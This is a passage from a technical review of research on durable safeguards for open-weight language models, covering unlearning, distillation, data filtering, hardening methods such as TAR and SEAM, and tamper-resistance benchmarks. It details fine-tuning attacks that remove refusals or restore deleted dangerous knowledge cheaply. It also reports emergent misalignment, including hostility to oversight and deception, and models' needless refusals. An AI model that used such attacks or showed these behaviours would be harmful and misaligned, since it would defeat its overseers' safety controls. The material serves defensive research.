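| JensUn, 200 steps | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Doubling the number of steps hardly changed how much the other methods lost to fine-tuning, but it made JensUn resistant even to training on closely related facts.

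Singh and colleagues also ran a version of the held-out test. They retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. It recalled 5% of those facts after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, far below the original 76%. But the rise suggests that some of the knowledge was still in the weights, because facts about one topic don't reveal facts about another. A more patient attacker might recover more, since Deeb and Roger broke one defence designed to resist fine-tuning by trying many learning rates and training lengths.

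JensUn also seems to have caused more disruption than the 0.1% rule would permit. It lowered accuracy on retained facts from 60.1% to 56.0% and MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7%. This suggests that some disruptive unlearning can last, though it doesn't refute Sondej and Yang, because accuracy and loss are different measures.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a model may resist relearning because it has become worse at learning anything. Their method, which trains against simulated relearning, reduced the return of deleted facts while raising accuracy on new tasks by an average of 3.5 percentage points, so a model can resist relearning without becoming worse at learning in general. The answer quality and MMLU scores for JensUn measure what the model can already do, but not how well a company could teach it something new.

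### Copying the answers into a new network

Developers usually judge unlearning by a model's answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that methods that change the weights assume a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge is left. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that this assumption can fail badly. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages matched the English-only model's almost perfectly. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

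Distillation instead trains a new network, starting from random weights, to match the same predictions. The distilled network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It started without the hidden knowledge and did not gain it by copying the predictions.

In practice, developers don't have an English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the knowledge with ordinary unlearning and then distilled the resulting model. This made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model that had never seen the data. Distillation worked less well when the unlearned model had kept some of the unwanted skill or lost some of the wanted ones.

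Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here β sets the scale of the noise, and a larger α erases more of the old network but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering while using 60–80% of the computing power that filtering needs, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Those figures come from small models unlearning Korean and arithmetic, although the method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP. Many developers already distil large models into ones that are cheaper to run, and they could apply unlearning first with little extra computation.

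### Never learning the facts

A developer can avoid the question of whether a model has hidden knowledge by removing the dangerous facts from its pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered out harmful information about weapons of mass destruction. On a test of that knowledge, filtering reduced the model's margin over random guessing by 33%, without harming useful abilities.

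*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of whether such ignorance lasts. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter used a second classifier to rescue harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data.

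The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled Circuit Breakers, a leading method that scrambles a model's internal states on dangerous topics.

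Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning can be cheap to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, looked at models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and data filtering has been their main safeguard. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

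Removing viral proteins from the training data mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and this selectivity increased with model size. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Removing only some families of virus hardly changed performance on the remaining families.

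The removal did not last, because fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle in much larger models. Each result comes from a single training run, and the tests measure general performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. In both, the most effective fine-tuning used the kind of data that the filter had removed, and the computing power was cheap. The protection from filtering therefore depends largely on how hard that data is to get, and for proteins, most of it is public.

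### Giving dangerous knowledge its own weights

Filtering also keeps knowledge from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), lets a developer choose which weights each training text can change. This makes one kind of knowledge collect in weights that the developer can later delete.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added four small modules to each layer of a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on a virology text always changed the virology modules, but changed the shared weights only about half the time. The full model knew virology about as well as an ordinary model, and removing its virology modules made it perform much like one trained on filtered data. That similarity held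 in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

The method did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model would need to do equally well. When only half the data had labels, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant not to know, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. Once a module has specialised in virology, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts too.

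This is good evidence that a developer can separate kinds of knowledge, but weaker evidence that the separation would stop an attacker. The simulated attacker had only about 0.5 million tokens to retrain on, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more. They also did not test how refusal training or other post-training affects the separation.

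### Whether knowledge is the best case for separation

Individual facts seem the most promising things for a developer to keep separate. A model can recall one organization's founding date without knowing another's, so removing facts one by one gives up little useful generalization. By contrast, a model needs something like a shared core to refuse on topics it was never trained to refuse.

Deeb and Roger deliberately limited their test to facts that nobody could guess, but much dangerous knowledge, such as a method for making something, often follows in part from general science. Even the protein models could partly infer what had been filtered out of their training data. After Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed a third of its gap to the original unfiltered model on a separate set of viral tests. Roland and colleagues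 accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

A model can also use facts it doesn't know if the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding Circuit Breakers to their filtered models helped against this. But no defence they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents to consult.

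Removal is therefore most useful for details that are hard both to infer and to find. If the missing step in making a weapon is in a public textbook, an attacker can put the page in the prompt. But if the attacker can't find the step in any source, they can't put it in the prompt or retrain the model on it, and they can get it from the model only if it is still hidden in the weights.

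## Hardening the weights against deliberate fine-tuning

Developers can't leave some abilities out of a model, such as the writing skills behind a scam email. For these, some researchers try to harden the weights by training the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that it stays safe after a real one. Hardening tries to improve the weights an attacker will have after fine-tuning, as well as the released weights that ordinary safety training improves.

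### A simulated attacker inside the training

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and then repeats these steps:

1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model on harmful data for 64 steps.
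2. TAR measures how unsafe the attacked model is.
3. In the outer loop, TAR goes back to the weights from before the attack and changes them in a way that should make the attacked model safer. The same update also preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

The training looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ × average of *L*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and *L* increases as those weights become less safe. *R* increases as the unattacked model gets worse at predicting ordinary text and as its internal states on that text move further from their starting values. The two λs set the balance between safety and ability.

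TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, which avoids tracing all 64 steps backwards to calculate exactly how the attacked weights depend on the original ones. It computes which change would make the attacked weights safer and applies that change to the original weights.

The defence depends heavily on the choice of *L*. For dangerous knowledge, TAR trains the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about each next token of the dangerous text. With this goal, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its 64 steps. With the more obvious goal of making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make the loss jump in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For refusals, *L* is the loss from direct preference optimization, which favours refusals over harmful answers.

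Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and includes RMU, an unlearning method without hardening, for comparison. The last two columns show accuracy on other subjects.

| Field | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
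|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, the attacks restored most of what RMU had removed but little of what TAR had removed. But TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, compared with about 45% for the original model.

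TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

TAR is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is meant to make it ruin the model. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Henderson and colleagues for "self-destructing" models. At each training step, SEAM does four things:

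1. It computes the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers, *g*(harmful), and on ordinary ones, *g*(ordinary).
2. It changes the weights so that these two gradients point in more nearly opposite directions.
3. It raises the loss on the harmful answers, so that an attacker has further to train.
4. It trains the model to refuse the harmful requests.

The second step minimizes the cosine similarity between the gradients, and the full training loss is

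*L*(unlearning) + α *L*(refusal) + β cos(*g*(harmful), *g*(ordinary))

Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. Computing the cosine's gradient exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so they estimate it by shifting the weights slightly and recomputing the two gradients.

To see how the trap works, suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of its loss is (2, 1) for harmful answers and (−1, −1) for ordinary ones. An attacker who trains it on harmful answers with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1) in one step. This lowers the loss on harmful answers by 0.5 but raises the loss on ordinary answers by 0.3, so the model gets worse at ordinary answers as it learns to give harmful ones.

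SEAM uses generalization to help the defender by adding a coupling between harmful skills and general ability. In the five-behaviour example, coupling helped the attacker, because training against one safeguard weakened the other four. The kernel account also predicts that ordinary fine-tuning should do no harm, because a step that improves ordinary answers makes harmful ones less likely.

To test whether the trap covers more than its training data, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with SEAM on seven categories of harmful requests, then attacked it with data from seven others. They varied the strength of the attack by changing its learning rate. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and general ability as average accuracy on four standard tests.

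| Attack | Harmfulness, no defence | General ability, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The trap generalized to new categories of harm. As the attacks got stronger, the undefended model became harmful and kept nearly all its ability, while the SEAM model lost about half of its ability and gave no harmful answers. The weakest attack was an exception. It narrowly succeeded by the standard of Wang and colleagues, who count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%.

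Attacks did little damage to the general ability of models trained without the cosine term, so the collapse seems to come from the coupling.

SEAM also protected against contaminated data, which a company might use by accident. When a fifth of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, fine-tuning raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 76.6% and the SEAM model's to 9.5%, with no loss of general ability.

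These results come from models with at most 8 billion weights. Most of the attacks trained on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, and the largest used 10,000 examples. The harmful data for the defence and the attacks came from the same collection, even when the categories differed. Wang and colleagues also tried a few attacks adapted to SEAM, but they left for future work any attacks that optimize for one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, which is what a serious attacker would want to do.

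The collapse is also a smaller setback for an attacker than it may seem. It ruins only the copy they fine-tuned, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can try again with the original. An attacker therefore doesn't need to restore the collapsed model, which Wang and colleagues report is extremely hard to do.

### An attacker that learns

TAR's simulated attacks are slow to run and come from a set that the developer chose in advance. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces them with a second neural network that learns to attack. This network takes the model's internal states on a harmful request as input and produces an adapter designed to make the model comply.

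The two networks train in turns, each staying fixed while the other learns. First the attacking network learns to produce more damaging adapters, then the model learns to prefer the safe answer even with the adapter attached. The model trains on ordinary tasks separately, with no adapter attached, so that safety training and capability training interfere less with each other. The independent researcher who weakened the coupling behind emergent misalignment also trained a model's weights with adapters attached, but froze each adapter first, whereas AntiDote's attacking network keeps adapting to the defence.

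Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, the largest, Gemma-3-27B, gave harmful answers 9.8% of the time with AntiDote. The rate was 44.2% with ordinary safety training, 33.0% with TAR and 13.5% with Booster, an earlier hardening method. They report that AntiDote lowered scores on tests of general ability by less than 0.5%, far less than TAR did.

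This is a mild test, because a deliberate attacker could fine-tune on harmful data alone. Booster came close to AntiDote here, but when Hossain and colleagues searched for the strongest attack on each of two models, Booster did hardly better than no defence. The same was true of SDD, another method meant to degrade a model under harmful fine-tuning. AntiDote may hold up better, but its narrow lead over Booster is weak evidence that it would.

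### Whether hardening carries over to new attacks

As with refusal training, the developer can simulate only some of the attacks that a hardened model will face. So far, hardening seems to generalize better to new harmful data than to new methods of attack. SEAM withstood most attacks that used unfamiliar categories of harm, and TAR withstood some that used data absent from its training. But Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR less reliable when the attacker trained an adapter or used an unfamiliar learning rate.

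Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, independently tested TAR on a model that TAR's developers had released. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, shuffling the training data differently each time. The original results fell within the range of these runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model. Other small changes to the set-up made the attacks succeed more consistently.

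Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also restored much of the restricted knowledge. As in Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments, the facts must still have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the attacker's training unstable at the start. If so, TAR hinders some forms of training without removing the restricted knowledge. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on ordinary biology might restore that knowledge by accident.

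Reporting an average can hide such failures. Qi and colleagues note that the original TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, mostly variations on one another. Only two used adapters, and these were the ones that largely broke the defence. An average is a sensible measure when the concern is accidents, but an attacker needs only one method that works. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state which attacks a defence covers, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

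The gap between claims and independent tests extends beyond TAR. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best result is resistance to only several hundred steps. The different units may explain part of this gap, because each training step usually uses many examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. For TAR, though, both figures are in steps. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues' attacks succeeded within 1,000. A later version claims resistance to only hundreds.

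Casper and colleagues add that defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. They suggest that simulating a wider range of attacks might make the resistance more general, but that post-training may never be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

Resistance to fine-tuning also carries over poorly to attacks without fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that such attacks raised success rates against TAR and SEAM models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. SEAM generally did worse than TAR, which makes sense because its trap goes off only when someone trains the model on harmful data. When Kuo and colleagues included one of these attacks in the hardening, success rates fell by 10–20%, so developers can extend the protection,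 but so far only modestly. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper that also tests a self-destructive model, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance for the same reason.

### The conflict with later correction

If hardening did work well, it would also make a model harder for its developer to correct, because developers and attackers both alter a model by changing its weights. TAR and SEAM protect whatever behaviour their training data presents as safe, even if the developer chose that behaviour badly.

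Suppose a developer hardens the example model's refusals about weapons, then learns that it refuses to tell customs officers which chemicals are controlled. The developer would naturally fine-tune it on good answers to such questions, but these may closely resemble an attacker's data. A model hardened with TAR might fail to learn from them, and one hardened with SEAM might lose its general ability.

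A mistake in a model's character would be more serious. Character training can spread a value to many situations that the training examples don't cover, and hardening could make a bad value difficult to remove from any of them. The experiments on TAR, SEAM and AntiDote deal with harmful answers and dangerous knowledge, so they don't show how hard it would be to correct a hardened value.

One reply is to harden a model only against learning particular harmful abilities and leave it free to change in other ways. The best evidence for this comes from SEAM, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original and hardened versions of Llama-2-7B on four ordinary tasks. The hardened version did about as well as the original, scoring slightly lower on maths problems (17.3% versus 18.8%) and slightly higher on following instructions (43.7% versus 40.4%).

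They also tried a real correction by fine-tuning both versions on helpful answers to 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. The hardened model's rate of needless refusals on XSTest fell from 16% to 8%, and it still refused 98% of the unsafe requests. The original model's needless refusals fell from 24% to 14%, but it refused only 90% of the unsafe requests. So hardening allowed the correction and kept it from weakening refusals of unsafe requests. But the hardening had not treated these answers as harmful. The customs example is harder because the developer has to reverse something the hardening was built to protect.

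TAR shows that hardening can be difficult to keep narrow. The model that Qi and colleagues tested had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, although its developers had meant to restrict only dangerous knowledge. A developer would want to correct this kind of mistake later.

Another reply is that the developer could keep an unhardened copy, correct it, harden it again and release the result. Hardening is the last stage of training, and SEAM's takes only 500 steps, so repeating it should take little compute compared with pretraining. The developer could also use the copy for worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which hardening might otherwise obstruct. The argument is sound, but none of the studies of TAR, SEAM or AntiDote tests the full cycle of correction and renewed hardening. An attacker could also steal the unhardened copy, and keeping one doesn't help users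 who have only the hardened weights and want to correct the model themselves.

Developers could also harden only the weights they release. Casper and colleagues' comparison of open and closed models supports this indirectly, because the developer of a hosted model has other ways to protect it, and hardening would make the model harder to correct. The drawback is that any mistake in released weights is permanent, since the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

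The last two replies largely resolve the conflict for developers, who can keep a version that is easy to correct and publish one that isn't. But they shift the problem to people who download the model, such as a hospital that needs it to discuss dangerous pathogens. With today's methods, the downloaded model is more likely to have lost abilities the hospital needs than to be impossible for the hospital to correct. If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo the hardening, a hospital with suitable data could probably undo it too.

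## Testing how far safety and its loss spread

A developer who has trained or hardened a model needs to know how broadly the model's safe behavior generalizes, and how much of it someone could remove by attacking one part of it. Few researchers have measured both on the same model. Jagadeesh and colleagues came close when they taught a model beneficial traits and then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, but their comparison model was not trained with reinforcement learning.

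### A two-way test

A developer can measure how far safety spreads by dividing harmful requests into categories, training the model to refuse requests in only some of them, and checking how often it refuses requests in the rest. To measure how far the loss of safety spreads, the developer can take a copy of the trained model that never leaves the laboratory, fine-tune it to comply with requests in one category, and check how often it still refuses requests in the others.

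In this invented example, the developer trains refusals on weapons and fraud, then attacks the weapons refusals. The harmless fine-tuning and the attack are separate runs of equal length, and both start from the model in the third column.

| Category | Refusals at the start | After refusal training | After harmless fine-tuning | After the attack | After the attack, if loss spread as far as safety |
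|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 20% | 95% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Fraud | 20% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 26% |
| Hacking | 20% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 11% |
| Harassment | 20% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 11% |

Refusals rose by 75 percentage points in the trained categories and by 60 in the others, so the spread of safety is 60/75, or 0.8. Compared with harmless fine-tuning, the attack lowered refusals by 80 points in weapons and by 10 in each other category, so the spread of loss is 10/80, or 0.125. Safety spread further than its loss, which is a favourable imbalance. In the last column both spreads are 0.8, as the kernel account would predict for small training steps, and the model refuses hardly any hacking requests even though the attack did not target those refusals.

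A refusal rate may not show all of the loss. In the five-behaviour example, the model with surplus training could lose much of its score before any behaviour fell below the target. A real model that still refuses fraud requests might likewise be close to complying. The developer should therefore repeat the attack at several lengths. If fraud refusals collapse soon after weapons refusals, the imbalance delays the loss only briefly.

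### Controls

Without the run on harmless data, a developer could blame the attack for damage that any fine-tuning would do. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful content, raised attack success from 9.2% to 17.1% overall. The rate rose in 14 of 22 categories, including from 10% to 40% for hacking. Tests of refusal training need a similar control, in which the starting model is trained for just as long on ordinary helpful answers.

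Each category also needs enough test requests. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports results for five categories under several automated jailbreaks. With one jailbreak, fine-tuning on a harmful dataset raised the success rate from 0% to 50% for crime but left it at 8.3% for chemicals. The percentages fit groups of only 12 to 21 requests, so the loss may be less uneven than it looks. A rise from 11.8% to 23.5% for manipulation after harmless fine-tuning is probably two more requests out of 17. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with 12 requests per category and 2.5 points with 400.

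The developer should also repeat each training run with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, because using more requests doesn't remove the variation between runs. When Qi and colleagues reshuffled the data for attacks on TAR, some runs did far more damage than others.

The held-out categories must not overlap with the trained ones. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, excluded requests that fit two categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. They looked for weights that support harmful answers and set them to zero unless ordinary tasks also relied on them. In their main experiment, they removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. When they chose the weights using a single category, harmful answers became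 much less common in the other categories.

This is good evidence that safety can spread between categories, although it comes from editing weights rather than from training. The edited models also refused more harmless questions about finance, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. To test whether the loss of safety also spreads between categories, those examples would have to come from one category, with the rest held out.

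### TamperBench and the search for the strongest attack

A weak attack can make any safeguard look durable, so Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to search for strong attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one changed its internal states while it ran.

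They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, for 7,560 trials in total. From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. For example, a model that started at 59% had to stay above about 53%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were.

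Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmful fine-tuning combined with a jailbreak was usually the most damaging attack, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker gains little by adding the jailbreak. In a smaller test of larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, while its 8-billion-weight counterpart scored 0.83 under the same attack.

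The limit on lost ability matters because a broken model can look dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues maximized harmfulness without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but give answers too poor to be of much help.

Even with the limit, the harmfulness score depends on both how willing a model is to answer harmful requests and how well it answers them. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally resisted tampering a little better than their base models. For the version with 4 billion weights, the average score under malicious attacks was 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without it. Llama-3 showed the opposite pattern, with higher scores for the post-trained models, most clearly at the smallest size. After the attacks, the post-trained and base Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained models seem to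 have written better answers to harmful requests. Their higher scores therefore don't show that post-training made Llama's refusals easier to remove.

The limit also doesn't count any ability the model lost when the defence was applied. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five defended models, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by about 27 points before any attack, 8 of them because the model didn't answer in the requested format. Testers should report ability both before and after the attack.

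Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned the Booster defence, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. Booster may help a company whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but a developer who tested it only against the weak attack would greatly overestimate its protection.

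TamperBench combines all harmful requests into one score, so it measures how badly refusals fail but not whether the failure spreads from one category to another. A developer could use the same kind of search in the second half of the two-way test and score each category separately. The search should maximize harm in the attacked category, since that is what an attacker would care about.

### TamperTest and the whole fine-tuning run

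Most tests check a model only before and after an attack, so a safeguard that fails at step 50 can look the same as one that lasts for 400 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead measure the model throughout the run and compute

tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

Here *t* is the training step. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The fine-tuning lasts 500 steps, with a check every 100. Dividing the integral by the length of the run gives a score between 0 and 1.

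The table applies this to three invented models, joining the checks with straight lines.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Product at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds until step 400 | 0.7, then 0.3 at step 500 | 0.6 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Fails by step 100 | 0.7 at step 0, then 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.20 |
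| Barely works | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 throughout | 0.18 |

A test at steps 0 and 500 would give the same result for the first two models, although one resisted for much longer. The third model gets few of the dangerous questions right, but it scores lowest because it can't do much else.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety and capability at each step, before taking the area under the curve, so the score only counts safety and capability that occur together. A model that is perfectly safe but useless for half the run, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the other half, scores 0. Multiplying its average safety by its average capability would give 0.25.

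Of the 11 models tested, the TAR version of Llama 3 came last, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% right, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer, which counts as safe on this test.

Small differences in the ranking mean little, because each test had only 100 questions. A version of Llama 3 trained with another defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321 and the undefended model scored 0.316, but the undefended model was also a newer version, Llama 3.1. Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. The integral rises with general ability as well as resistance, so it is most useful for comparing versions of the same model.

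An average over the run also differs from the worst case. An attacker can save copies during fine-tuning and keep the best one, so a short period in which the model is both capable and unsafe may be enough. Checks every 100 steps could miss that period. A developer should report both the integral and the earliest step at which an attack succeeds, and should check more often at the start of the run.

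### Scoring emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the loss of safety spreads from one behaviour to another rather than from one category of request to another. The measured rate depends on the judge model and on the cut-off, the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. If a judge model rates 100 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and 5 score below 30 while another 15 score between 30 and 80, the misalignment rate is 5% with a cut-off of 30 and 20% with a cut-off of 80.

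*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark from November 2026 that separates eight behaviours:

- abusive content
- hostility to human oversight
- help with weapons of mass destruction
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination (stating false information as fact)
- sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)

It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, because giving bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice is not a sign of spread. For each behaviour, they computed

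shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 55% is a shift of 0.5, because the rate rose by 45 of the 90 points it could have risen. Measuring change this way makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a modest change look large. For example, Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers 70% of the time on the deception test, and an average rise of only 12 points counted as a shift of 0.425.

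The researchers also trained control models on good answers, using the same prompts as the bad dataset in 12 of 13 cases. The control for insecure code used mostly different prompts. The average shift across all controls was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the bad datasets, so the damage came from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning in general. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 when trained on the insecure-code control, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The controls are therefore most convincing when the prompts match.

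The researchers measured general ability separately and flagged any model that lost more than 5 percentage points of it while becoming more misaligned. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift of the eight models, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers often differed in what had gone wrong. On the eight general questions that most earlier studies used, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, although their shift for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate still tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It is useful for checking whether a model has changed, but not for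 measuring how far the change spread across behaviours.

The researchers tried 15 combinations of thresholds to see how much the choice mattered. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and most models' average shifts varied by only 3–12%. The two judge models agreed well with each other (0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less with the human annotator, at about 0.6 on average and 0.30 for weapons of mass destruction. Part of the gap may be because only one person labeled the sample, which deliberately included many hard cases. Even so, a developer who needs to know whether a model's refusals of weapons requests have weakened should have experts check those answers.

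Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the reported uncertainty leaves out variation between seeds. A developer could extend EMERGE into a two-way test by training one good behaviour and measuring the other seven, then training against that behaviour and measuring them again.

### Release decisions based on the worst case

The two-way test helps a developer choose between training methods. Before releasing a model's weights, the developer also has to consider what happens if every safeguard fails, because the release can't be undone. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, at over 3 million a month.

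Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a simple way to estimate this:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

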